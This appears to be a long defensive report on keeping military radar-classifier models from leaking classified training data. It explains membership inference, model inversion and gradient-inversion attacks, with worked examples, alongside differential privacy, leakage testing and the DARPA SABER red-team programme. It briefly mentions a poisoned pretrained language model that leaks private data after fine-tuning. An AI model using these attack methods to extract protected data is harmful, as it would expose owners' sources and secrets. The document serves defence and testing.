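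Under the highest-level rule, the classifier is Top Secret because of ten recordings out of 3,000. The owner can retrain without those ten, which brings the model down to Secret and should barely affect its accuracy. But if they were the only recordings of one of Cedar's modes, the drones could no longer recognise that mode.

Under the same rule, the owner would have to leave Cedar out altogether to get an unclassified model. With the weights from the earlier example, a Cedar signal at 4.0 GHz and 1.0 millisecond would then score −12.5 for Alder and 0 for Birch. The drone would report Birch with near certainty, mistaking a missile-guidance radar for a target-acquisition radar. The commander could lose drones because the Cedar recordings were protected this way.

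The recordings are already Secret, so compilation could raise the classification level but not lower it. To raise it, an official would have to explain what the three classes reveal together that the recordings do not. That would be difficult with three radars and much easier with a model covering every radar in a region.

Whether the model can be downgraded depends on why the Cedar recordings are Secret. If they are Secret because of where the receivers were, testers can check the model for traces of those receivers, and finding none might justify a lower level. If the secret is that the owner can recognise Cedar at all, testing can't justify a lower level, because any working model will identify the enemy's Cedar signals.

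| Rule | Level of the classifier | Drones | Ally | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level of training data | Top Secret, or Secret without the ten recordings | Only if the commander accepts the probable loss of classified material | Only with approval to release material at that level | A few recordings can ground a useful model |
| Compilation | At least Secret | As above | As above | An official must explain what the combination reveals |
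| Downgrading after tests | Possibly unclassified, if only the source is secret | Possible | Easier, but release still needs approval | Testing takes time, and a later attack may succeed |

The tests would also have to keep pace with updates. If the owner retrained the classifier every month and testing took six weeks, every downgraded version would be out of date before it flew. Frequent releases would also give an enemy more versions to capture and compare.

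For the drones, the owner would do best to make two separate decisions. The commander and the intelligence service, not the testers, should first decide whether the enemy can be allowed to learn that the owner recognises Cedar. Testing whether the model would also reveal how the owner got the recordings is worthwhile only if they say yes.

The ally's request raises other problems. If a third country supplied some of the recordings, that country decides their classification, and the manual presumes that disclosing them without permission would cause damage. The ally could also run its own radars' signals through the model and discover that the owner has been recording them. The owner could keep the model on its own computers and let the ally submit signals. This would protect the weights, but the ally's aircraft could not use the model in flight, and anyone who broke into the connection could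 probe the model.

Refusing is also risky, since the ally's aircraft might then meet Cedar without recognising it. Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that over-classified information may never reach coalition partners who need it. He also warned that an adversary might obtain shared information through a partner with weaker security. He was commenting on a plan to automate some of these decisions (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

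In a memo on 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to begin a small trial within six months of AI-aided classification tools that the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. A notice to industry in August described the existing process as slow and manual, with high error rates and frequent over-classification. Faster decisions would help an owner who updates models every month, but only if the classification guides the system uses contain a workable rule for model weights.

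### The Pentagon's plans to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning secure facilities where companies could train generative AI models on classified data. These would be general-purpose text models, not sensor models, but they raise the same question of what a model retains from its training data. Companies' models were already using classified material to answer questions, but training would store some of that material in the weights.

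The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to train copies of companies' models in data centres accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials planned to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

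These controls protect the data during training but do not determine who may use the finished model. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports a warning from Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that a model shared across the whole department could give people information they were not cleared to see. Software can check a user's clearance before opening each file in a document store, but a trained model blends its sources and cannot reliably identify which ones an answer came from.

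A sensor model could leak restricted information to people on its own side in the same way. If maintenance crews and intelligence analysts used the same classifier, a technician testing it could see that it identifies one particular destroyer, even if that fact was restricted to a few analysts. The owner could train a separate model for each level of access, which would take more training and testing, or give most users a version that reports only the type of ship. With the second option, someone who captured the weights could still find the extra classes.

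As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that training on classified data has begun. Most public news is about the use of finished models. In May the department reached agreements with seven technology companies to use their AI on classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026). By September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

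The Pentagon has renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order to use that term for AI. It then removed details of the office's priorities and structure from the public website, so outsiders now have less information to judge progress by. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, adds that the site names only the office's head and principal deputy. The head, Cameron Stanley, has said that existing programmes and partnerships will continue.

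### Sharing combat data in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine has gone further in opening wartime data to outside developers. Its Avengers AI Labs platform holds more than five million labelled battlefield frames and sensor data on millions of detections of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most of this data comes from DELTA, Ukraine's battle management system. On 25 September 2026, Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a partnership that gives British companies access to the platform. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but had never given a foreign country access to the platform itself.

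Ukraine's defence ministry says it anonymises the data, releases them after a delay to protect people who are still fighting, and makes companies work inside a secure perimeter from which they cannot download the underlying dataset. Britain's defence ministry is inviting proposals from up to a dozen companies, particularly for drones that can operate without reliable communications or satellite navigation.

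The partners can therefore train on the frames without receiving them. Livingstone's account does not cover what happens to the trained weights. A company cannot put the weights on a drone if they stay inside the perimeter, but if they leave, they may carry traces of the data that the download ban is meant to protect.

A rough calculation suggests that today's reconstruction methods could recover little of the footage from the weights. A colour frame of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million numbers. The counting rule from Shen and colleagues implies that a model with ten million weights could determine at most eight such frames, out of more than five million. The rule covers only one kind of attack, and an attacker who already knew something about the scenes might do better. Still, the download ban probably protects most of the footage, even if the models leave. The bigger risk to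 Ukraine may come from what the models can do, since a captured British drone could show Russia which of its vehicles the model recognises and how to disguise them.

Russia has built a platform of its own. *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), a report by the state-owned outlet Sputnik, repeats the defence ministry's October announcement that developers of unmanned systems can use processed video from small first-person-view drones, other multirotor drones and fixed-wing aircraft. The ministry said that more than 40 organisations had joined and that the platform had certified security measures, including encryption and authentication.

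Those measures keep outsiders away from the data and identify the people who use it, but they would not stop an authorised developer from copying footage. Sputnik mentions neither a download ban nor a delay. A careless or disloyal employee at any of the more than 40 connected organisations could expose Russia's data. Ukraine's partners pose the same risk, though its secure perimeter should limit how much any one of them can take.

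Both platforms hold mainly images, which are less sensitive in one respect than intercepted radar signals, because Russia already assumes that Ukrainian drones can see its tanks but may not know that someone has recorded a radar's wartime reserve mode. A country that wanted to share radar recordings on a similar platform would have to remove details of the receiver as well as names and places. Delaying their release would do little to protect recordings of a mode that its owner still planned to use.

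### What official guidance requires and advises

American rules bind the armed forces once an official has classified a model. The Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* (2012), last amended in January 2025, covers declassification and changes of classification level. The summary in the department's *Information Security Policies* lists a companion volume on storing, transmitting, transporting and destroying classified information. Officials can choose whether to classify a model as Secret, but if they do, its owner must protect it as Secret material.

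Guidance written specifically for AI is mostly advisory. In May 2025, the NSA, the American cyber defence agency CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*. It is aimed at any organisation that trains or runs AI systems, so its recommendations need some adapting for a sensor.

| Subject | Advice in *AI Data Security* | What it could mean for a sensor model |
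|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Use reliable sources, track where data came from, and check that nobody has altered them | Keep the date, place and receiver for each batch of recordings, separately from the model |
| Access control | Sort data by sensitivity and restrict access accordingly | Separate the people who need the recordings from those who need only the model |
| Encryption | Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing | Cover weights, class lists and preprocessing settings as well as recordings |
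| Logging | Keep a signed record of changes that nobody can rewrite | Record which batches went into which version of the model |
| Disposal | Erase storage devices securely before reusing or discarding them | Include old versions and the copies that training software saves along the way |

The same guidance recommends that an AI system's output should generally be classified at the same level as its input. This works for a system that summarises secret documents, but not for a threat sensor. The sensor's input is a pulse the enemy has just transmitted, and its output may reveal that the owner can identify the radar. That secret comes from the training data, so the input's classification is a poor guide to the output's.

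NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is a taxonomy of attacks and defences but imposes no requirements. Its list of privacy attacks is a useful checklist for anyone proposing to downgrade a model's classification. The list includes data reconstruction, membership inference, model extraction and property inference. Property inference means learning general facts about a training set, such as estimating Cedar's share of the recordings from a stored average.

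Congress has started to make some of this advice mandatory. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys and to make contractors follow it. The framework must address risks including training data tampering and model theft. Contractors' duties will depend on the terms the Pentagon writes into their contracts.

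Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers the disposal of models as well as data. NATO's security rules bind members that handle its classified information. Under these rules, a document must be classified at least as highly as its most highly classified part, and only the originator can lower that level. Applied to models, this would resemble Matheny's rule, but a classifier trained on recordings from six allies might need the agreement of all six before anyone could downgrade it.

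An ally may also withdraw its recordings, or a model's owner may discover that some recordings should never have been in the training set. Deleting the files does not remove their influence from models already trained on them. If the owner has logged which recordings went into each version, they can find the affected models and retrain them. Without that log, they would have to retrain or withdraw every model that might have used the recordings.

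## Training and testing a model so that it leaks less

The owner of a learned sensor model has the most control over its secrets before training begins, because afterwards traces of the recordings may be anywhere in the weights. The owner can choose which recordings and classes to use, replace real recordings with artificial ones, train the fielded model only indirectly on the real data, or add noise during training. Each choice protects only some secrets, and most reduce accuracy somewhat.

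### Leaving out what the task does not need

A recording that was never used in training cannot leak from the model's weights, even through attacks invented later. A drone that will patrol one coast needs to recognise only the emitters there, including civilian and friendly ones, so its training data can leave out the rest. Leaving out an ally's radar to protect the ally is risky, because the classifier may then report that radar as hostile.

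Owners can also leave out some measurements. Direction and power help little in identifying a radar's type, but they may reveal where the receiver was. The classifier for the three invented radars doesn't use pulse width, so its weights reveal nothing about pulse widths. But it couldn't distinguish two radars with the same frequency and pulse interval.

Developers often rescale a model's inputs using the average and standard deviation of the training data, then store both numbers with the model, which leaks information about that data. They could avoid this with almost no effort by rescaling with the receiver's frequency limits instead. If the receiver covers 2 to 12 GHz, they would subtract 7 from every frequency in GHz and divide by 5. That puts every input between −1 and 1 and reveals only the receiver's band, which the captured hardware would show anyway.

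Uneven numbers of recordings are harder to hide. When Cedar had a tenth as many recordings as Alder or Birch, its border with Birch moved from 3.5 to 3.59 GHz. The owner could discard nine-tenths of the Alder and Birch recordings, which would make the network less accurate, or count each Cedar recording ten times. Counting them ten times restores the border, but it also makes the network fit those few recordings more closely, so they are easier to detect in a membership test.

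### Merging and renaming classes

Suppose twelve ships carry Cedar and the owner can tell them apart. If the aircraft would jam all twelve in the same way, it needs only one class for Cedar. Merging the twelve ships' classes into one hides the owner's ability to recognise individual ships, and the crew loses no information they would have acted on. Alder, Birch and Cedar each call for a different response, so merging any two of them would remove information the crew needs.

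The owner has to merge the labels before training, because merging only the output leaves all twelve classes in the weights. Even with merged labels, a network may still distinguish the ships internally if that helped during training. The owner can check by training a small second classifier to identify the ship from the network's internal values. With twelve equally common ships, guessing would be right about 8% of the time, and a much higher score would mean that a captor might also be able to tell the ships apart.

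Replacing the class names with code numbers costs no accuracy, but a captor with its own radars can undo it.

### Synthetic recordings

A simulator can generate Cedar pulses from a few settings, such as a frequency of 4.0 GHz and an interval of 1 millisecond. These pulses contain no background noise from a real flight or quirks of a real receiver, so training on them protects information about how and where the owner collected its data, but not Cedar's parameters, which the engineers typed into the simulator.

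The classifier loses accuracy wherever the simulator differs from the real radar. If Cedar's interval drifts as its transmitter warms up and the simulated interval does not, the classifier will miss some real signals. Developers can measure this loss by testing the classifier on real recordings that they keep out of training. The protection weakens if engineers tune the simulator to match one particular intercept, because the synthetic data then contains the details of that intercept.

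A generative model trained on real recordings can produce more realistic signals, but it may memorise and reproduce some of those recordings. MERL's *Private, Secure, and Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of work at Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories, describes a way around this. The researchers took a public diffusion model, a type of image generator, and adapted it to private data using differential privacy (the noise method explained below). They then trained classifiers on its output. A classifier trained only on this output has the same privacy guarantee as the generator.

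The public base model needs checking as well. The same laboratory showed that an attacker can tamper with a pretrained language model so that it leaks private data after someone else trains it further. The poisoned models still passed standard tests of usefulness. An owner who downloads a base model for a sensor faces a similar risk.

### Training a second model on the first one's answers

In distillation, developers train one model, the teacher, on the secret recordings. They then run the teacher on other signals, such as public or simulated ones, and train a second model, the student, to match its outputs. They install only the student on the aircraft.

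The student is trained on public or simulated signals instead of the recordings, so an attack that rebuilds training records from its weights should recover only those signals. Some traces of the recordings can still reach the student. If the teacher has memorised an unusual intercept, it may produce odd outputs for similar signals, and the student may learn to reproduce those outputs.

Suppose the three-emitter classifier is the teacher, and it learned from too few Cedar recordings, so its border lies at 3.59 GHz. A student that learns from the teacher's scores will copy all nine numbers, and a captor can work out from them both the shortage of Cedar recordings and the precision of the receiver. A student that learns only from the teacher's labels will still put the border near 3.59 GHz, so a captor can still infer the shortage. But its weights will depend mainly on how long the developers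 trained it, which hides the receiver's precision. This student will also be overconfident. At 3.2 GHz and 1.55 milliseconds, where the teacher gives Alder 78%, it might report Alder with near certainty.

A more protective version divides the recordings among many teachers, say 100, and trains the student on their majority vote, with random noise added to the count. One recording can change only one teacher's vote, so it seldom changes the result. The method works poorly for rare radars. If the owner has ten recordings of Cedar, at least 90 of the teachers were trained without any, and they will outvote the others.

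### Training across sites without pooling recordings

Federated learning lets allies train a shared model without giving each other their intercepts. A coordinator sends the current weights to every site. Each site trains on its own recordings and returns only the changes to the weights, which the coordinator averages before starting another round. This also protects the recordings from a break-in at a central store, but it does not protect the finished model, which every partner receives and any of them may lose. The model may also be less accurate if each country has recorded different radars, because their updates pull the weights in different directions.

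The updates can give away the recordings. In the three-emitter classifier, one signal changes a class's weight on a measurement in proportion to

(probability − target) × measurement

and it changes the constant in proportion to (probability − target) alone. The target is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Take an Alder signal at 3.2 GHz and 1.55 milliseconds, to which the classifier gives a probability of 77.72%. The three numbers for Alder are −0.7129, −0.3453 and −0.2228. Dividing the first two by the third gives 3.20 and 1.55, which is the recording itself.

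Averaging an update over many recordings doesn't necessarily hide each one. Suppose the site sends one update based on that signal and 49 others, all at Alder's typical values of 3.0 GHz and 2.0 milliseconds. The classifier already gets those 49 right with near certainty, so they add almost nothing to the update, and the same division still gives 3.20 and 1.55. The update therefore reveals the unusual recording, which might be of a wartime reserve mode.

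Deep networks are harder to analyse, but experiments indicate that their updates also leak training data. NIST, the American standards institute, has published examples of training data beside the copies that an attack by Hitaj and colleagues extracted from model updates. MERL reports that larger batches do not eliminate the leakage. In one of its experiments, an attack recovered a person's recognisable facial features from updates that combined many images. For a radar, the equivalent would be recovering the characteristics of one transmitter rather than of one pulse.

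Cryptographic methods can let the coordinator see only the sum of the partners' updates. This protects ten partners better than two, because with only two, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one unit of training data can change a trained model. It is the only method here that limits every possible attack on a unit, including attacks nobody has thought of. A training process *M* satisfies it if

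P[*M*(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one unit, and for any set S of possible results. The process includes random noise, so the same data can produce different models. A small ε (epsilon) means that an observer can learn little about whether the unit was there. δ (delta) allows for rare exceptions, and a guarantee with δ = 0 is known as pure.

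The formula limits membership inference. If S is the set of models that would make the attacker answer "yes", the left side is the share of members the attacker catches, and the probability on the right is the false positive rate. With a pure guarantee of ε = 1, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives can catch at most 2.72 × 1%, or about 2.7% of members. The same reasoning applied to the answer "no" gives a second limit, which is stricter when ε is large.

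| ε | Most members an attacker can catch at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.996% |

If a radar's owner thinks there is a 5% chance that an enemy recorded one of the radar's modes, a positive membership test on a model with ε = 1 could raise that estimate to at most 12.5%. In the earlier example of an unprotected model, a positive test raised it to 30%.

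### Choosing what to protect

A differential privacy guarantee covers one unit of data, such as a pulse, an intercept or an emitter, and the owner chooses the unit. If the owner guarantees ε = 0.1 for each pulse, the ε for a group of pulses grows in proportion to its size. It is 5 for an intercept of 50 pulses and 100 for an emitter that supplied 1,000. At ε = 100, some results could be up to 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely with the emitter's data as without it. That bound is too loose to protect the emitter, though an attack might still fail for other reasons.

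To protect the whole emitter at ε = 1 this way, the owner would need ε = 0.001 for each pulse. It is usually better to treat the emitter as the unit of protection from the start and limit the combined influence of all its pulses.

Hiding more recordings takes more noise, which makes the stored information less accurate. Suppose developers store the average frequency of 3,000 recordings, each between 2 and 12 GHz. Changing one recording can move the average by at most 10 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.0033 GHz. Adding random noise of about that size protects any one recording with differential privacy at ε = 1 and makes no practical difference to the sensor. If 1,000 of the recordings came from one emitter, hiding them all to the same degree would take 1,000 times as much noise, about 3.3 GHz, and the average would be useless.

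### Training with noisy gradients

Developers usually apply differential privacy to a network by changing how each training step works:

1. Choose a random batch of units, such as emitters.
2. For each unit, calculate the gradient, here the direction and size of the change it calls for in the weights.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length C to that length.
4. Add up the gradients and add random noise to every number in the total, with a standard deviation of σ × C.
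5. Divide by the expected batch size and adjust the weights.
6. Keep a running total of the privacy used, and stop before it exceeds the limit.

The shortening in step 3 stops an unusual recording from changing the weights much more than others do, and the noise hides its remaining effect. The resulting privacy guarantee has a small δ, which owners normally set well below one divided by the number of units.

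Training this way reduces accuracy mostly on rare radars. Suppose the unit is one recording, and there are 1,000 recordings of Alder and ten of Cedar. If each step uses about a tenth of them, it includes about 100 Alder recordings and one Cedar recording. With C and σ both set to 1, the Alder recordings can together pull the weights with a strength of up to 100. The Cedar recording can pull with a strength of up to 1, which is the same as the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. More steps would average out some of the noise, but each one weakens the privacy guarantee. The sensor might therefore keep its overall accuracy but stop recognising Cedar, the missile-guidance radar.

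The total length of the noise also grows with the square root of the number of weights being trained. It is about 1,000 times the typical noise on one weight for a million weights, and 100 times for ten thousand. This is one reason to start from a model trained on public data and adjust only a small number of weights, as MERL did with its generator.

### How much noise is enough

Developers often choose a large ε to preserve accuracy, and membership attacks still tend to fail. MERL attributes this to the fact that differential privacy assumes a worst-case attacker. Its researchers propose a measure that instead assumes the attacker is realistically uncertain about the data, and find that the risk can be small even when ε is large.

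This argument applies only partly to an intelligence service. The enemy is unlikely to know most of the other recordings in the training set, which makes its attack harder. But it knows what its own radars transmitted, and when, far better than an ordinary attacker knows a stranger's records. An owner who accepts a large ε is relying on a judgement about what the enemy knows, and should test the model against an attacker with that knowledge.

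*Explanations Leak* (2026) tested a membership attack on a classifier of EEG (brain-wave) recordings. The attack was 58% accurate on the baseline model and 26% to 57% accurate with differential privacy at ε between 1 and 10. When the attacker was also given counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different answer, accuracy rose to 77% on the baseline and to between 43% and 68% with differential privacy. The lowest figures may overstate the protection, because on an evenly divided test an attacker who is right 26% of the time could reverse every answer and be right 74% of the time.

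A captor can work out such explanations by changing a signal step by step until the captured model's answer changes, so testers should assume the enemy has them even if the sensor never displays any. Captors can also bypass defences that act only on the model's output. Shi and Sagduyu protected their radio classifier by altering its scores, but someone with the weights could compute the unaltered ones.

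Radio researchers have also begun to test differential privacy, mainly for sensing people. *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* adds noise to the features that a Wi-Fi sensor releases, not to the training of a classifier. Besides membership inference, it tests attacks that try to identify the person, tell which of five locations the signal came from, and reconstruct the original data. A radar owner could use similar tests to check whether an attacker can identify the individual transmitter or the receiver's location. There appear to be no published figures for both accuracy and leakage in a military radar classifier trained with differential privacy, so an owner would have to measure the trade-off on its own data.

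### The secret that training cannot hide

These methods can all hide an individual recording, but not the fact that the model recognises a particular radar.

Differential privacy cannot strongly protect Cedar itself in a model that has to recognize Cedar. Suppose the owner tried, making every recording of every Cedar the protected unit. A useful model names a given Cedar signal correctly 95% of the time. With a pure guarantee of ε = 1, a model trained without any Cedar data would have to give the same answer at least 95% ÷ 2.72, or 35%, of the time, which it will not do. If it gave the right answer 1% of the time, ε would have to be at least the natural logarithm of 95, about 4.6, and a captor could easily tell the two models apart.

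Cedar's typical values are nearly as hard to hide, because model inversion does not depend on any one recording. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* notes that inversion works the same way on a record whether or not it was in the training data. In a medical example, the results for records of both kinds were almost identical. Gaps in the model's coverage also stay visible, because the captor can still try its own reserve modes on the model.

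An owner can therefore use these methods to protect its sources, its individual intercepts and perhaps its ability to recognise particular ships. But to hide the fact that it can recognise Cedar at all, the owner has to leave Cedar out of the model.

### Setting up a leakage test

A leakage test should start from the inventory of secrets and a written description of the attacker. For equipment that may be lost, testers should have the model's weights, the files stored with them, earlier versions of the model and whatever the enemy is likely to know about its own radars. They should also set the pass threshold before seeing any results. Otherwise, a team that is running late will be tempted to accept whatever leakage it measured.

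| Part of the test | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|
| Planted records | At 1% false positives, no attack finds more than 3% of them in any class |
| Most exposed real recordings | The same limit for each recording, over repeated training runs |
| Inversion | Reconstructions are no closer to the protected recordings than those from a model trained without them |
| Stored files | No label, average, range or log reveals a listed secret |

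These numbers are illustrations, and a more sensitive source would justify stricter ones.

Planted records, or canaries, are artificial signals that testers add to the training data so that they know which ones the model has seen. MERL used them to estimate the worst leakage from shared updates. Testers might invent 1,000 unusual signals, pick 500 at random for training and keep the rest out. Ordinary-looking signals would make the model look safer than it is, because it is hard to tell whether the model was trained on them.

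The results can also expose a faulty privacy guarantee. Suppose an attack flags 40 of the 500 signals used in training (8%) and 5 of 500 that weren't (1%). A pure guarantee allows a ratio of at most e^ε, so a ratio of eight suggests that ε is at least 2.1. If the developers had promised ε = 1, their software might be faulty, but the counts could also partly be luck. At the usual 95% confidence level, and treating the signals as independent, they show only that ε is at least about 0.9. The same percentages from 10,000 planted artificial signals would show that ε is at least 1.7 and disprove the promise. Planting that many might affect the model's accuracy, so testers would use a separate copy trained in the same way.

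Real recordings need a separate test, starting with those most likely to stand out: the few examples of a rare radar, a class recorded on a single flight, and signals close to a border. The testers train many copies of the model, each on a random half of these recordings, and measure how well an attack can identify the copies trained on a particular recording. *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks* (2024), a study of location data, similarly measures the risk to one specific target over many releases. It also looks at low false positive rates, which matter to an enemy that can't follow up hundreds of false leads.

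Inversion attempts need a control, since a reconstructed Cedar pulse may resemble a secret intercept simply because all Cedar pulses look alike. The testers should train a second model on Cedar recordings from other sources and attack that as well. If both reconstructions are equally close to the secret intercept, the attack has revealed what Cedar pulses generally look like, but the testers have no evidence that it has revealed the intercept.

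Testers can reuse some existing attacks. Trail of Bits wrote its PrivacyRaven tool to simulate model extraction and label-only membership inference, and was still adding inversion in 2021. OpenDP's *Privacy Attacks Repository* lists published attacks by type of data and target, and links to code for some of them. Testers would need to adapt most of these attacks to pulses. NIST's taxonomy gives testers and owners from different organisations a common vocabulary.

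### Averages and failed attacks

A model can pass a leakage test on average and still expose its most sensitive training recordings. Suppose an attack tries to identify which recordings were used in training. Out of 10,000 training recordings, it does no better than chance on 9,990 but recognises the other ten every time. Its average accuracy on the training recordings is 50.05%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even at a 1% false-positive rate, it identifies only 1.1% of them, compared with 1% by chance. If the ten came from a hidden receiver near a test range, the attack has exposed the secret the owner most wanted to protect.

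Sanjaya and Mishra found this unevenness when they used a chip's power consumption to test for membership. Some classes leaked much more than others, although the attack beat guessing on nearly all of them. Besides the average, they reported how many members the attack caught at a 1% false positive rate. An owner should ask for that figure for each class, and for each recording that would reveal a source.

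A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. If testers plant 100 records and the attack finds none, its true detection rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 planted records, again with none found. Even then, the result applies only to the attack the testers tried, with the computing power and knowledge they had.

Tests and mathematical guarantees are most useful together because tests give a lower bound on leakage and guarantees give an upper bound. If the best attack tried identifies 2% of the training set's members and the guarantee allows no more than 20%, the best possible attack would identify between 2% and 20%. Without the guarantee, the owner would know only that the figure is at least 2%.

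### What SAILS sought

In February 2019, Kegelmeyer (2019), of Sandia National Laboratories, described the available remedies for leaks of training data as "a distressingly shallow set of ideas". That month IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, presented a programme to find better remedies, called Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS). According to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program*, the aim was for developers to be able to trust that a trained model would not inadvertently reveal sensitive information.

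IARPA's SAILS program was meant to address both model inversion and membership inference, whether or not the attacker had the model's weights. Research teams could change the training procedure, the model's design, or the processing before and after it, but they had to preserve accuracy and speed as well as privacy. According to Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI*, the program planned four six-month competition rounds, with teams delivering working software. IARPA intended to test this software with published attacks and score it against the best existing methods, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA announces Proposers’ Day for SAILS, TrojAI*.

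SAILS was due to run from November 2019 to December 2021 and to cover speech, text and images, but not radar. There appears to be no public record of any contracts, results or papers from it. It may never have started, or its results may be classified. At the same event, IARPA also presented TrojAI, a programme that looked for hidden triggers planted in AI models. By contrast, TrojAI had produced just over 150 publications, its manager told AFCEA, a defence and intelligence association.

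### What SABER tests

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is paying for tests of military AI under realistic conditions. It announced the programme in March 2025 in a call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). The call notes that most published attacks assume free access to a model's weights and full control of its inputs, which an enemy may not have. The programme's web page, DARPA's *SABER*, concludes that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

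SABER is building a red team, a group of specialists who play the enemy. It plans two nine-month exercises with four experiments each. The red team will try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle in the first exercise and make drones fail their missions in the second. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's first manager, told SIGNAL Media for *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". SABER's team will also attack the sensors, data links and training pipeline.

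Leakage has only a minor place in this. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a briefing for bidders, lists eight points of attack, and one is probing a model to extract information or recreate its training data. But the programme scores the red team with

*R* = 1 ÷ (θ_P × *P* + θ_T × *T* + θ_C × *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, and each θ is the importance given to its factor. A vehicle slowed from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour would have a *P* of 0.5. The formula does not count stolen information, so a red team that rebuilt a secret training image would earn no credit unless the image helped it stop the vehicle.

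DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) also states that the programme "is not interested in defense", although the red team will share what it learns with the developers whose systems it attacks. The experiments will compare several levels of access, from full possession of the model to almost none. That comparison could help a sensor's owner judge which attacks are realistic in the field. The FAQ also allows receivers that use AI to detect and characterise signals, provided they support the AI system under test.

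DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but the first known contracts date from 1 February 2026. Lockheed Martin received one worth about $4.7 million, according to the contract-tracking site BidPulsar. BAE Systems received $3.9 million to develop attack techniques and assess vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). Its contract runs until 31 January 2028, and HigherGov, another tracking site, lists 51 bids under the call. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract for field tests and attacks that work in the physical world.

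If the programme kept to its planned four months of preparation after February, the first exercise began around June 2026 and will end in early 2027. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026. The work is classified up to Secret, and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish, so outsiders may learn little even after the exercises end.

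## Protecting the model on equipment that may be lost

Training methods such as differential privacy can hide individual recordings, but a useful model still reveals which radars it recognises. To keep that secret on a drone or aircraft that may not come back, the owner has to stop a captor from getting a working copy of the model. Some of the equipment on the EP-3 that landed on Hainan in 2001 was designed with capture in mind, but much of it was not.

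### Why the captured cipher machines did little damage

Sixteen cipher machines were still on board when the EP-3 landed, but the U.S. Navy and NSA team rated the damage from lost cipher equipment and keys as low. It mainly credited the design of U.S. cipher equipment. Designers assume from the start that an enemy will eventually get one of the machines, so security depends on keeping the key secret. The key is a string of random numbers that normally changes every day, and an enemy who has the machine and a recording of the encrypted messages still can't read them without that day's key.

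The crew erased the keys from all sixteen machines, threw out about 95% of the printed keys and codebooks, and tore up the rest by hand. If Chinese specialists pieced the scraps together, they could have read some American messages from 31 March and 1 April, mostly short-lived tactical reports.

Under a "no compromise" principle, holders of signals intelligence material were supposed to protect it at all times and destroy it if it was in danger. When the crew failed to destroy it, nothing else limited the damage. The investigators recommended also designing intelligence equipment on the assumption that it could be captured, with encryption and rapid overwriting of disks.

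This advice applies only in part to a learned sensor model, because the secret is what the model has learned. Its owner can't change the fact that it recognises Cedar, whereas the owner of a cipher machine can change the key.

The model also has to be readable while it runs. To score a signal for Alder, the three-emitter classifier multiplies the pulse interval by 25 and subtracts 37.5, so the processor needs both numbers unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. However, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers, reports that encryption methods of this kind need a lot of computing power, so they are a poor fit for a receiver that has to recognise a missile radar at once.

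Ordinary encryption can make capture tolerable if the model is switched off, but the owner needs other protections while it is running.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each flight has a 2% chance of leaving an intact model in enemy hands. The chance of at least one such loss passes 50% on the 35th flight and reaches about 87% by the 100th. If every drone carries the same model, the first loss exposes nearly everything that later losses would.

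The 2% might arise if one flight in ten ends in a crash or forced landing, the enemy reaches 40% of those drones, and half of the drones it reaches contain a readable model: 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.02. Technical protections can reduce only the share of reached drones that contain a readable model.

| Recovered drones with a readable model | Risk per flight | Risk over 100 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 87% |
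| 10% | 0.4% | 33% |
| 2% | 0.08% | 8% |

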